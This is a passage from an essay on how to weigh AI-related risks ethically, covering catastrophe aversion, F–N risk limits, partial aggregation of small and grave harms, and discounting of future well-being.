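In the example as described, ranking A above B on the basis of squared deaths seems to me a mistake, because it makes nobody in the town better off. In real accidents, though, losing many people together does have effects of its own. Rheinberger and Treich mention that the US president and vice president do not fly together, since one crash could then kill both. The economist Thomas Schelling described a case in favor of flying together. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available aircraft has an unknown defect. Each member's chance of survival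 is the same however they split up, but if they all take the same plane, there is almost no chance that some will be left to mourn the others.

An assessor can count these effects as harms and keep the utilitarian sum. Suppose each death in the town causes surviving friends and relatives a total loss of 20 points. Option A's loss is now 120 points. Option B's expected loss is still 100, because a catastrophe leaves no one in the town to grieve. Suppose also that 9,000 people in nearby villages depend on the town and would each lose 5 points if it disappeared. That raises B's expected loss by 45 points to 145, so A now ranks first under the utilitarian sum. This does not violate the Pareto principle, because the villagers have a reason to prefer A.

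Cass Sunstein's case for giving priority to catastrophes is of this kind. He compares a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths, and would address the first problem before the second. Rheinberger and Treich report his reason as being that losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. That may well be right, even without counting the generations who would never be born after a still larger disaster. But it is a claim about consequences, which an assessor can try to estimate. If she includes the collapse of institutions in the harm and also squares the number of deaths, she counts the collapse twice.

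### One town at a time, or the whole country

Rules that count deaths differently depending on how they cluster generally violate separability, the condition that a choice should not depend on people it does not affect. Rheinberger and Treich report that many scholars see this as a defect. An assessor using such a rule can reach a different answer depending on which unaffected people she includes in her study.

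Fleurbaey's rule ranked B, with a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in the town, above A, with one certain death. If we also count 9,000 people on a distant island who will have a well-being of 100 whatever the town does, A scores 99.98 and B scores 99.97. The rule now ranks A first, even though nothing has changed for anyone in the town or on the island.

Squaring deaths has a related problem. If 1,000 towns face the original options independently, an assessor who looks at one town finds B 1,000 times as bad as A. Across the whole country, A kills exactly 1,000 people. B kills 1,000 on average, with a good chance that it wipes out no town or just one. Average squared deaths are 1 million under A and about 2 million under B, so an assessor who looks at the whole country finds B only about twice as bad.

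This last result depends on the towns facing separate dangers. If one failure of a shared AI system would destroy every town at once, B would again be 1,000 times as bad for the country as A. An assessor who evaluates each user of a system separately will miss this.

### Equal risks and large accidents

Many people want risks to be shared equally and also want to avoid large accidents. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these aims conflict when a utility function scores outcomes by the number of deaths. If such a function always ranks a more balanced distribution of risk between people higher, it must also rank a gamble on the number of deaths above a known death toll equal to the gamble's average.

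Two people are enough to show why. Suppose Ana's and Ben's risks are independent.

| | Both die | One dies | Neither dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's risk is 20%, Ben's is 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Both have a risk of 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Both rows have 0.2 expected deaths. Sharing the risk equally lowers the chance of exactly one death by 2 percentage points and raises the chances of two deaths and of none by 1 point each. An assessor who looks only at the number of deaths can prefer the equal split only if she also prefers a coin toss between two deaths and none to one certain death, a preference called catastrophe acceptance.

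In an experiment by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, people made the choice that Keeney's theorem describes. A disease threatened 100 islanders, half of them northerners and half southerners, and serum was limited. Participants could give everyone a 10% chance of dying, or give northerners 5% and southerners 15%, with 10 expected deaths either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal risks, although this made the death toll slightly more variable. Their choices matched their views on which plan was fairer almost perfectly, so they were probably thinking about fairness rather than the spread of deaths.

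The theorem assumes that people's risks are independent, and the conflict can disappear if they are not. Option A gives every resident the same risk and never kills more than one person, because each resident is safe if someone else is the victim. A can therefore fully satisfy an assessor who cares about both equal risks and avoiding catastrophes. But few real hazards resemble a lottery with exactly one victim, and an engineered virus, for example, can't be limited to killing one random person.

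Assessors can also score more than the number of deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), by Keeney and Robert Winkler, distinguishes the fairness of the process that exposes people to risk from the fairness of the deaths that result. Their model includes both, along with the loss of life. An assessor who uses it can favor equal risks without having to prefer large accidents, but she must decide how much of one aim to give up for the other.

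### When one district bears all the risk

Large projects such as power plants often put a small group at risk while other people get the benefits, as Keeney noted in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*. Suppose the danger to the town now falls on one district with 100 residents. Option C is certain to kill one of them, chosen at random. Option D has a 1 in 100 chance of killing all 100. Each option still has one expected death, but each resident of the district has a 1 in 100 chance of dying, and the other 900 people in the town are safe.

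| | A: one of 1,000 | B: all 1,000, or none | C: one of the 100 | D: all 100, or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of well-being | 99,900 | 99,900 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Lowest individual prospect | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Sum of square roots of prospects | 9,994.999 | 9,994.999 | 9,994.987 | 9,994.987 |
| Lowest well-being in each outcome, averaged | 0 | 99.9 | 0 | 99.0 |
| Deaths in the worst possible outcome | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
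| Sum of square roots in each outcome | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Equally-distributed equivalent | 99.80 | 99.90 | 99.80 | 99.81 |
| Squared deaths (lower is better) | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

The two rules that use prospects rank A and B above C and D, because the district's residents have worse prospects than everyone else. The square roots of prospects barely differ here, but their sum would drop to 9,990 if the victim were one known person. Neither rule distinguishes A from B or C from D. Rheinberger and Treich show that any rule that depends only on people's prospects is neutral about catastrophes.

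The rules that use outcomes treat A and C alike, since one person dies in both and anonymity makes it irrelevant where she lives. Several of them do distinguish B from D. Squared deaths, for example, gives D a tenth of B's score, because confining the danger to the district limits the size of the disaster. An assessor who wants to avoid catastrophes therefore has a reason to concentrate a hazard on a few people. This rule does not penalize unequal risks, so she would need to add a separate term for them.

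*Quantifying Harm* gives a similar case, in which two policies each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most of us would feel differently about a policy if its victims all came from one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans, than if they were a random selection. The paper discusses a proposal by Hoda Heidari and colleagues to reflect such reactions through probability weighting. If each person i has a probability pᵢ of suffering one unit of harm, the weighted expected harm is

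w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(pₙ)

The function w raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, as people tend to do when they make choices. Setting w(p) = p removes the weighting and gives ordinary expected harm.

The results depend heavily on how many people share the risk. One common choice for w is a curve proposed by Drazen Prelec, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65). Under this curve, killing one known person counts as 1 death. Tossing a coin to decide which of two people dies counts as 0.91 deaths, which reflects the common feeling that it is worse to single someone out. But spreading the same expected death over the district counts as 6.7 deaths, and spreading it over the whole town counts as 29.8. An assessor using these figures should therefore prefer killing a known person to killing a random one from the district or the town, which contradicts that common feeling.

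*Quantifying Harm* also notes that people sometimes ignore very small probabilities instead of exaggerating them. If w treats 1 in 1,000 as zero, option A counts as harmless even though someone will certainly die. Whatever w is, weighting each person's probability cannot distinguish A from B. If the assessor instead weights the probability of the whole event, B's 1,000 deaths count as 29.8 and A's certain death counts as 1, so the assessor prefers A. An assessor who uses probability weighting must therefore still decide whether to apply it to each person's risk or to the whole event.

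### Whether people are averse to catastrophes

A government might prefer A simply because its citizens do. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Surveys have mostly found the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

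In one of the studies, 20% of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In another, by Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, over 70% of several hundred students preferred reducing accidents that kill one person to reducing accidents that kill 300, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

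The closest test of option A is *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), by Max Hammerton, Michael Jones-Lee and V. Abbott. They compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with an independent risk to each member that gave the same expected number of deaths. In a group of 100, the independent risks leave a 26% chance of at least two deaths. Of the 118 participants, 100 approved of the certain death, which counts as evidence of catastrophe aversion. When Keller and Sarin repeated the study, however, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

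Wording can produce a reversal like this. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. People choose between a program with a certain result and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everyone does. When told that 400 people would die under the certain program, 78% chose the gamble. When told instead that the program would save 200 people, 72% chose it. James Druckman later mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain program.

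The type of hazard seems to matter too. A study of nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion, while one of road accidents found catastrophe acceptance. Rheinberger's road study estimated that people treat the harm of an accident with d deaths as proportional to d^0.84, so they consider six deaths in one crash about as bad as 4.5 deaths in separate crashes. Officials may also differ from the public. Members of the Swedish public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death, but Swedish administrators were divided, with about 40% on each side. Twenty-two senior French officials showed strong catastrophe aversion, though their responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers.

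These answers are to hypothetical questions, most involving fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are little evidence of how people would weigh an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths. Where people do seem to accept catastrophes, it may also be for reasons an assessor should not adopt. Psychologists have found that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises, but someone who cannot imagine the difference between 10,000 and 20,000 deaths has not thereby judged them equally bad. In Rheinberger's study, participants said that planners should answer for repeated small accidents but treated rare large ones as bad luck, which would be a poor excuse for a planner who knew the odds.

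In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff made the more radical argument that no function of the number of deaths, N, adequately measures an accident's social cost. They rejected the common assumption that this cost was proportional to N^α, with α greater than 1, partly because an accident can signal future trouble. A minor failure of an unfamiliar technology may alarm people more than a bus crash that kills 30, and that alarm may be justified if the failure shows that the safeguards do not work. An assessor can respond by raising her estimate of how likely a disaster is, without changing the weight she gives to deaths.

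### Limits on how often accidents may happen

Despite this evidence, several European countries have safety rules that allow for catastrophe aversion. Engineers draw an F–N curve, which shows for each number N how often accidents with N or more deaths happen in a year. Both axes are logarithmic. The regulator adds a straight line to the diagram and treats a hazard as intolerable if its curve rises above that line at any point. The formula for the line is

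F(N) = C / N^α

where C sets how strict the limit is and α is the steepness of the slope. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times as rare. If α is 2, it has to be a hundred times as rare. Regulators who use these limits first reject the options that fail and then apply cost-benefit analysis to the rest. Cost-benefit analysis is itself neutral about catastrophes, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value, so any catastrophe aversion comes from the slope of the line.

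Suppose two plants produce the risks in A and B every year, and C is 1. The first plant kills one person a year, which is exactly at the limit for any slope. The second kills 1,000 people once every 1,000 years on average.

| Slope α | Accidents with 1,000 or more deaths may happen | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Once in about 32 years | Passes easily |
| 1 | Once in 1,000 years | Exactly at the limit |
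| 2 | Once in 1 million years | 1,000 times too frequent |

Rheinberger and Treich interpret a slope above 1 as catastrophe aversion and a slope below 1 as acceptance. This works for comparing these two plants, but a slope of 1 is not neutral in general. A third plant could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, each as frequent as the line permits. It would pass, although it would kill about 7.5 people a year. A fourth plant with 1.1 accidents a year, each killing one person, would fail. This happens because the test checks each accident size separately and never adds them up. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander showed in 1997 that this amounts to judging a hazard only by the accident size at which it comes closest to the limit or exceeds it most. A regulator who wants to penalize large accidents could instead limit the average of N^α, which takes every accident into account.

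The regulator also has to decide what the limit applies to. If ten plants each just meet it, together they can exceed it tenfold. For AI, she would have to choose whether the limit applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry.

AI companies have discussed similar limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes risk thresholds in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). These thresholds cap the estimated risk from deploying an AI system and usually specify both a probability and an amount of harm, such as a number of deaths. The Forum considers them the most direct link between risk and its effects on society but says they are currently hard to put into practice.

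A single threshold of this kind is one point on an F–N diagram, and a regulator who sets two has implicitly chosen a slope. Suppose she tolerates AI disasters with at least 1,000 deaths once in 10 years. The slope is 1 if she tolerates those with at least 100,000 deaths once in 1,000 years, and 2 if she tolerates them only once in 100,000 years.

The specialists' median forecast for a human-caused epidemic of the larger size is 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with more capable language models. These forecasts are 3 and 15 times the limit with a slope of 1, and 300 and 1,500 times the limit with a slope of 2. With a slope of 1, a somewhat more optimistic forecaster could conclude that the risk is tolerable today. With a slope of 2, she could conclude this only if she thought the specialists had overestimated the risk by a factor of several hundred. The regulator should therefore explain why she chose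 the slope. If her reason is that the public fears large disasters more than small ones, most of the surveys contradict it. She would have a better case if she could show that a disaster with 100,000 deaths does more than 100 times the damage of one with 1,000, for example by overwhelming hospitals that could have coped with the smaller one.

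## Many small harms against a few grave ones

AI fraud, leaks of private data and wrongful refusals, such as a system turning down a valid claim for benefits, rarely kill anyone. Each victim usually loses little, but there are a great many of them. An assessor who ranks these harms alongside deadly ones has to decide whether enough small harms can together be worse than a death.

Suppose everyone starts with a well-being of 100. Someone who dies loses all 100 units, and a fraud victim loses 1. A government can prevent either one death or a number of frauds, each against a different person. The table shows how many frauds are exactly as bad as the death under each rule.

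| Rule | Break-even number of frauds |
|---|---|
| Sum (utilitarian) | 100 |
| Sum of square roots (prioritarian) | About 199.5 |
| Sum of square roots, if the fraud victims start at 25 | About 99 |
| Sum of logarithms (prioritarian, γ = 1) | None |
| Leximin | None |

With square roots, the death is a loss of 10, because √100 is 10 and √0 is 0. A fraud is a loss of 10 − √99, or about 0.0501, so 200 frauds outweigh the death. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't always favor the person who would die, though. If the fraud victims have only 25 units each, a fraud is a loss of about 0.101, and the break-even number falls slightly below the utilitarian one.

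Logarithms make the death infinitely bad only because the death leaves the victim with exactly zero units. If the assessor gave the victim 1 unit for the life already lived, about 458 frauds would be as bad as the death.

Leximin gives no break-even number because it first compares the worst-off person under each option. If the government prevents the frauds, that person is dead and has 0. If it prevents the death, the worst-off are the fraud victims, who have 99. Even a billion more frauds would leave each victim at 99, so leximin would still favor preventing the death. A single fraud would reverse this choice, but only if it left its victim below 0.

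### How badly off someone ends up, or how much they lose

Many people who would prevent the death are thinking about who has the most to lose, rather than who ends up worst off. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory called contractualism around a similar idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that a moral principle has to be justifiable to each person separately, so only individuals' objections to it count. Philosophers call these objections complaints, or claims. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, measures the strength of a person's complaint by how much the policy affects her well-being.

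Suppose Ana has a well-being of 5, and a fraud would leave her with 4. Ben has 100, and a faulty AI-controlled machine would injure him and leave him with 10. Leximin favors protecting Ana, because 4 is less than 10. A view based on the largest complaint favors protecting Ben, who would lose 90 units while Ana would lose 1. The utilitarian sum also favors protecting Ben, but if 91 people in Ana's position each faced a fraud, it would favor protecting them, even though Ben would still have the largest single complaint.

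An assessor can combine the two ideas. Moreno (2022) argues in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* that the strength of a claim should depend on both the size of the benefit and how badly off the person is. If we measure complaints by the fall in the square root of well-being, for example, Ana's is about 0.24 and Ben's about 6.8, so Ben still comes first.

One objection to adding up complaints comes from cases like Curran's, in which an unconscious man is lying on a railway track and a bystander can stop the approaching train only by making its passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. One explanation is that no passenger suffers the total delay. Similarly, a million frauds may leave a million people each 1 unit worse off, but nobody loses a million units. Philosophers call this concern the separateness of persons.

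John Taurek took the idea furthest in 1977, when he argued that numbers never count. In his best-known case, David needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, and five other people need a fifth of it each. Taurek denied that saving the five is better, because there is no person for whom it is better that five survive instead of one. Moreno discusses Weyma Lübbe's proposal to toss a coin, which gives all six people a 50% chance. But by the same reasoning, a government should toss a coin between saving one person and saving a million, which Moreno concedes is a serious challenge.

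### Partial aggregation

Partial aggregation is a compromise that lets serious harms add up against one another but lets no number of trivial harms outweigh a grave one. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes Alex Voorhoeve's version as the most popular. The assessor measures each person's claim by how much that person would lose. She then ignores any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it, and chooses the option that satisfies the largest total of the remaining claims.

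Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest competing claim. If a death is 100 units of harm and a lost hand is 25, preventing five lost hands comes before preventing one death, by 125 to 100. A fraud that does its victim 1 unit of harm doesn't count against a death at all, but one that takes most of a pensioner's savings might do her more than 20 units of harm, and would then count. An assessor who uses this rule needs to know how losses are distributed among the victims. The average of about $40,000 per complaint in the FBI's figures could come from many similar losses, or from a few people who were ruined and many who lost very little.

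The most serious problem for a risk assessor is that the rule can rank harms in a circle, as Derek Parfit and others have pointed out. In the table below, a broken arm counts as 5 units of harm.

| Choice | Totals | Do the smaller harms count? | Prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost hands | 100 or 125 | Yes | The lost hands |
| 5 lost hands or 30 broken arms | 125 or 150 | Yes | The broken arms |
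| 30 broken arms or 200 frauds | 150 or 200 | Yes | The frauds |
| 200 frauds or 1 death | 200 or 100 | No | The death |

Whichever harm the assessor puts first, partial aggregation ranks preventing one of the others higher. So it does not reduce to the utilitarian, Rawlsian or Samuelsonian rule, because those rules rank outcomes by score, and a ranking by score cannot form a cycle.

A defender can reply that the rule gives a clear answer when all four options are available at once. The assessor then compares every claim with the strongest one, the claim against death. The assessor sets aside the broken arms and the frauds, and ranks the lost hands first.

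This reply works for a single decision, but it makes the ranking depend on what else is on the list. If another agency takes over preventing the death, the strongest remaining claim is against losing a hand. The broken arms then count again and take first place from the lost hands. A defender may accept this, because what we owe one person can depend on who else needs help. This is a bigger drawback in a risk register, where the assessor would have to redo the ranking whenever an entry dropped off.

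### When death is only a risk

Few AI risks make any particular person's death certain. If a death counts as 100 units of harm, a one-in-a-million chance of dying has an expected harm of 0.0001 units, a ten-thousandth of the harm of a fraud. Partial aggregation requires a way to decide whether a complaint against such a risk is trivial, like its expected harm, or grave, like death.

Francis tests the possible answers with an invented case. Eight million New Yorkers face a 1 in 10,000 chance of all being killed, and 100 Texans are certain to die. A rescuer can protect only one group. Protecting the New Yorkers saves 800 lives on average, but the popular versions of both the ex ante and ex post views favor the Texans.

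The ex ante view discounts each person's complaint by the probability of the harm. Each New Yorker's complaint is then worth 0.01 units, which is too little to count against certain death. Under the ex post view, a complaint's strength depends on how likely it is that somebody will die, whoever it is. If 100 million people faced independent risks of one in a million, about 100 of them would die, and their complaints would count as grave. But the New Yorkers will either all die or all survive, and since there will probably be no victims, their complaints are weak on many ex post views.

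Francis rejects the ex ante view because it gives far too much priority to victims we can identify in advance. Suppose a lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, and a rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so the ex ante view implies that the rescuer should save Ted. It even implies that the rescuer should save Ted's left hand rather than a trillion lives, if the lottery picks the trillion victims from a quintillion people.

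The ex ante view gives equally strange results for AI. In the earlier forecast of 14,000 expected deaths a year from engineered epidemics, each of the world's eight billion people has an expected loss of less than 0.0002 units. Someone who is certain to suffer a 1-unit fraud has a complaint more than 5,000 times as strong. With a cutoff of one fifth, a government would have to prevent the fraud rather than the epidemics.

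Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, accepts that people's complaints are only one part of morality and that concern for their well-being can outweigh those complaints. Francis replies that this concern for well-being would itself have to add up deaths without letting headaches outweigh them, and that a theory that did this would make the ex ante complaints unnecessary.

His argument against the ex post view uses a different lottery, with 100 million tickets, one of which is fatal. 99 million people hold one ticket each, so there is a 99% chance that someone will die. Another 99 million people are about to suffer a broken finger. The rescuer can either stop the lottery or prevent the broken fingers. The ex post view treats the lottery like a 99% chance of death for one known person, so the broken fingers don't count.

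Suppose only one person, Bill, has a ticket, which gives him a 1 in 100 million chance of dying. We may clearly prevent the broken fingers rather than remove that risk. We drive people to hospital with such injuries even though about one in ten million car trips in the United States ends in a fatal injury. So the broken fingers count against Bill's complaint. When the other ticket holders join the lottery, Bill's risk stays the same and nobody else has a larger one. If the fingers no longer count, that can only be because we have added together many people's small risks, which concern for the separateness of persons was supposed to rule out.

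Michael Otsuka defends the ex post view by arguing that the victim will be a real person, even if we don't yet know who. Francis answers that if Bill has a strong complaint because his number will come up, he also has it when he is the only ticket holder. We would then have to know the result of the draw before deciding whether to help the people with broken fingers. Steuwer argues that partial aggregation based on ex post claims is still far from a well-defined theory.

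Francis's own view starts from the lottery that picks 800 New Yorkers. If we should save them rather than Ted, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death must count against certain death. Each New Yorker faces the same risk whether the deaths would come separately or all together, so it should count in both cases. He therefore measures a complaint in two ways:

- Whether it still counts against a stronger complaint depends on the worst that could happen to the person.
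- How much it adds to the total, and whether it can stop weaker complaints from counting, depends on the person's expected loss.

A one-in-a-million chance of death is therefore grave enough to count against a certain death, but not grave enough to exclude a fraud from consideration. The eight million New Yorkers have 80,000 units at stake in total and the Texans have 10,000, so the rescuer should protect the New Yorkers.

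Joe Horton considers it unacceptable that this view requires preventing migraines for everyone in a sufficiently large population rather than saving one random Californian from death. He finds it bizarre to give absolute priority to saving a known person from death but not an unknown one. Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment. If air pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year. Few people think it obvious that production must stop, but more would think so if a chemical leak killed several known people with a rare allergy every year.

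The example shows that people react differently to known and unknown victims, but the reaction could be a mistake. Most passengers have never thought about the pollution deaths, and some might give up their films if they did.

This matters for AI because assessors rarely know who will die. If the death in the fraud example will strike one random person among a million, each person's expected loss from it is at most 0.0001 units. On Francis's view the frauds then count, and the break-even number is 100 again, as under the utilitarian sum. The standard ex ante view also agrees with the sum if the same million people face equal risks of both harms, because each person is better off with the smaller expected loss. Only under the ex post view should the assessor still always prevent the death. An assessor who adopts partial aggregation to stop frauds from outweighing deaths therefore has to accept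 the ex post view, with the problems Francis describes.

### Whether limits on aggregation weaken the case against catastrophes

Curran applies these views to a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that would almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone in it, and the research would halve that chance. The research would save 50 lives on average, but Curran argues that anyone who limits aggregation should pay for the treatment instead.

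Ex ante, the research is worth only 0.00005 units to each citizen. Ex post, the case for it would be strong if the citizens' risks were independent, because about 50 fewer people would die. But the citizens share the risk of a single catastrophe, so either all of them die or none do, and the philanthropist can be almost certain that treating the patients will not cost any citizen's life. He therefore cannot justify letting the patients die on the grounds that he expects to save other people.

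An ex post theorist could avoid this result by deciding which complaints count before discounting them for probability. Curran replies that a government could then never approve a flight path that saves many passengers time if a plane might fall on the one inhabitant of a remote island.

Curran also uses a test based on Voorhoeve's work. A person's complaint counts against a stranger's only if that person could permissibly refuse to bear the harm to spare the stranger. You may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, so losing a leg can count against a death. But it would be wrong to refuse to cross a slightly dangerous road to reach a choking child, so Curran concludes that tiny risks of death don't count against near-certain death.

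The road example is weaker evidence than it looks. Utilitarianism also implies that you should cross, because your expected loss is far smaller than the child's. The example shows that one small risk should give way to one large risk, which both sides already accept, but not whether 100 million small risks should also give way. On Francis's view they should not, because the citizens have 5,000 units at stake and the patients have 1,000.

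Much of this debate is about longtermism, the view that many of our decisions should depend mainly on their effects on the far future. Its defenders Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that high enough stakes override ordinary moral limits. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, objects that it matters how the stakes are divided among people. Lying to a murderer to save ten people is easy to justify, because each of the ten would lose more by dying than the murderer loses by being deceived. But preventing an enormous number of broken nails would not justify letting someone die.

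This objection does not apply directly to the people a catastrophe would kill, since each of them would lose far more than a nail. But Heikkinen extends it to the people who would never be born if humanity died out. He finds it plausible that being brought into existence is a benefit, but a smaller one than being freed from extreme poverty. Putting extinction ahead of poverty would then favor smaller benefits for a great many people over larger benefits for fewer. He adds that any project to prevent extinction has only a tiny chance of success. He compares giving cash to about a thousand very poor households with donating to AI research that has a tiny chance of helping a vast number of people, and argues that the most plausible views that limit aggregation favor the cash. He advises longtermists to argue against limits on aggregation, since a version of longtermism that respected them would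 recommend few real projects.

Moreno reaches a similar conclusion from Taurek's stricter view, which she thinks favors the near and medium term. But she also describes how people who reject aggregation could still agree to save the greater number. If nobody knows yet which group they will be in, a policy of saving the larger group gives each person a better chance of survival.

The same reasoning can reverse Curran's result. Suppose the ten patients will come from the country of 100 million, and its citizens have to choose a policy before anyone falls ill. Each has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming one of the patients, but the research would lower each person's risk of death by 5 in 10 million. Every citizen should therefore prefer the research, and this conclusion doesn't require adding one person's complaint to another's. A government that sets its budget years in advance is often in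 roughly this position, but a hospital with ten dying patients is not. Moreno adds that such an agreement can't include future generations, because people alive today already know they would lose from it.

Curran thinks her argument could count against limits on aggregation as easily as against spending on catastrophes. She suspects that no theory can consistently support stopping the train for the man on the track and also permit work on catastrophic risks. Her conclusion depends on how much a policy lowers the risk, not on the risk's initial size. With the cutoff of one fifth used here, even the standard ex ante view would let a complaint about an AI catastrophe be weighed against a certain death if the policy lowered each person's chance of dying by at least 20 percentage points. A policy that lowered that chance from 10% to 9% would be worth 1 unit to each person, the same as preventing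 a fraud.

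## People who will live later, and people who may never live

Some harms from AI would reach people born long after the decision that caused them. Suppose an AI system designs a toxic waste store with a flaw that will make it leak in 500 years and kill 20,000 people. Suppose also that these people will be born whatever anyone decides today. An assessor who follows the utilitarian rule counts their deaths at full weight, but many economists would reduce the weight by a fixed percentage for every year of delay.

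### Discounting later well-being

Economists call this percentage the pure discount rate. The table shows how much weight a loss of well-being keeps at three rates.

| Pure rate | After 35 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 2% | 50% | 14% | 0.005% |

At 2%, the 20,000 deaths count for about as much as one death today. At 0.1%, they count for as much as 12,000.

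Discounting well-being is easy to confuse with discounting money. Economists often set the rate for money with the formula

r = ρ + θg

where ρ is the pure rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If each doubling of what people have adds the same amount of well-being, θ is 1. With growth of 2% a year, people in 35 years will have twice as much, so an extra dollar will do them half as much good. A pure rate of 2% also halves the weight in 35 years, but it halves the weight of their lives. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, add that if climate change made later generations poor, g would be negative and a dollar could count for more in their hands than in ours. An assessor who already measures harm in deaths or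 well-being should leave out θg altogether, because it only corrects for the falling value of money.

The argument for a pure rate of zero is that a person's date of birth does not affect how much her suffering matters. Henry Sidgwick held this view, and the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928. A positive rate also violates anonymity, because the discounted total changes if two people born a century apart swap their levels of well-being, even though the levels themselves stay the same.

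Sidgwick accepted one reason to give later people less weight, which is that they may never exist. Chichilnisky and colleagues build on this by adapting Harsanyi's imagined observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone. Their observer has an equal chance of being each person, on condition that the person's generation arrives before humanity dies out. This leads to a utilitarian sum in which each generation's well-being is multiplied by the probability that the generation will exist. The Stern Review, a report on climate change for the British government, discounted future well-being by 0.1% a year for the same reason, which implies about a 10% chance of extinction per century.

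Later people are no less important under this rate, because a harm to anyone who comes to exist counts in full. But Chichilnisky and colleagues assume that human action has a negligible effect on the chance of extinction, and their examples are asteroids, supervolcanoes and the brightening sun. An AI policy may change that chance. If the assessor includes extinction risk from AI in the discount rate, a policy that makes extinction more likely also reduces the weight given to the future, which hides part of the policy's harm. She should use the rate only for dangers the policy cannot affect, and enter extinction from AI as a possible outcome.

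Kenneth Arrow accepted a positive pure rate, partly because he thought a rate of zero would require too much sacrifice from early generations. Suppose every generation has an income of 100, and only the first can invest. Each unit it gives up adds 0.1 to the income of every later generation. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the first generation must give up 48 units to maximize the undiscounted sum of well-being when 20 generations follow, and 99 when 1,000 follow. With a pure rate of 2% and 30 years between generations, all later generations together count as much as about 1.2 undiscounted generations, and the first should invest nothing. With a rate of 0.1%, they count as much as about 33, and the first should give up two-thirds of its income.

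Giving more priority to the worse off only partly avoids this, even though the sacrifice makes the first generation by far the poorest. If an assessor scores each generation by minus one divided by its income, which is a prioritarian rule, the sacrifice falls from 48 to 27 with 20 later generations, but only from 99 to 89 with 1,000.

Two other arguments for a positive rate are weaker. Some economists take the rate from market interest rates, but these reflect how people trade off their own spending at different times, and nobody born in 500 years can take part in the market. Others point out that people may care more about those close to them, as parents do about their children. That could justify caring more about our grandchildren than about strangers in the distant future, but not a constant 2% rate, which makes a stranger born in 500 years count about seven times as much as one born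 in 600 years.

### When there is no last generation

The sum also fails if generations never end. Total well-being is infinite whether every generation has 10 units or 5, so the sum cannot rank these two futures, although the first is better for everyone.

Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed in the 1960s that no complete ranking of infinite futures can treat all generations equally, satisfy the Pareto principle and be continuous, meaning free of sudden reversals. The problem is therefore not limited to rules that sum welfare. In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, Basu and Mitra (2003) proved that even without continuity, no social welfare function (a formula that gives every infinite future a score) can respect both the Pareto principle and equal treatment.

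The reason resembles the earlier proof that leximin has no formula:

- Give each generation its own fraction between 0 and 1 as a label. For any number p between 0 and 1, imagine a future in which every generation with a label below p has 1 unit of well-being and the rest have 0.
- Raise one of the poor generations to 1. By the Pareto principle the score must rise, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one.
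- Now choose a larger p. Infinitely many more generations are well off, so the score must lie above the whole gap, if necessary after two generations swap places.

Each p therefore has its own gap. As in the earlier proof, there are too few fractions for every gap to contain one, so no such formula exists.

An assessor can avoid this result by dropping the assumption behind it. If the yearly chance of extinction never falls below some positive level and the population does not grow too fast, the expected number of future people is finite. If there is also a limit to how good or bad a life can be, the survival-weighted sum is finite too.

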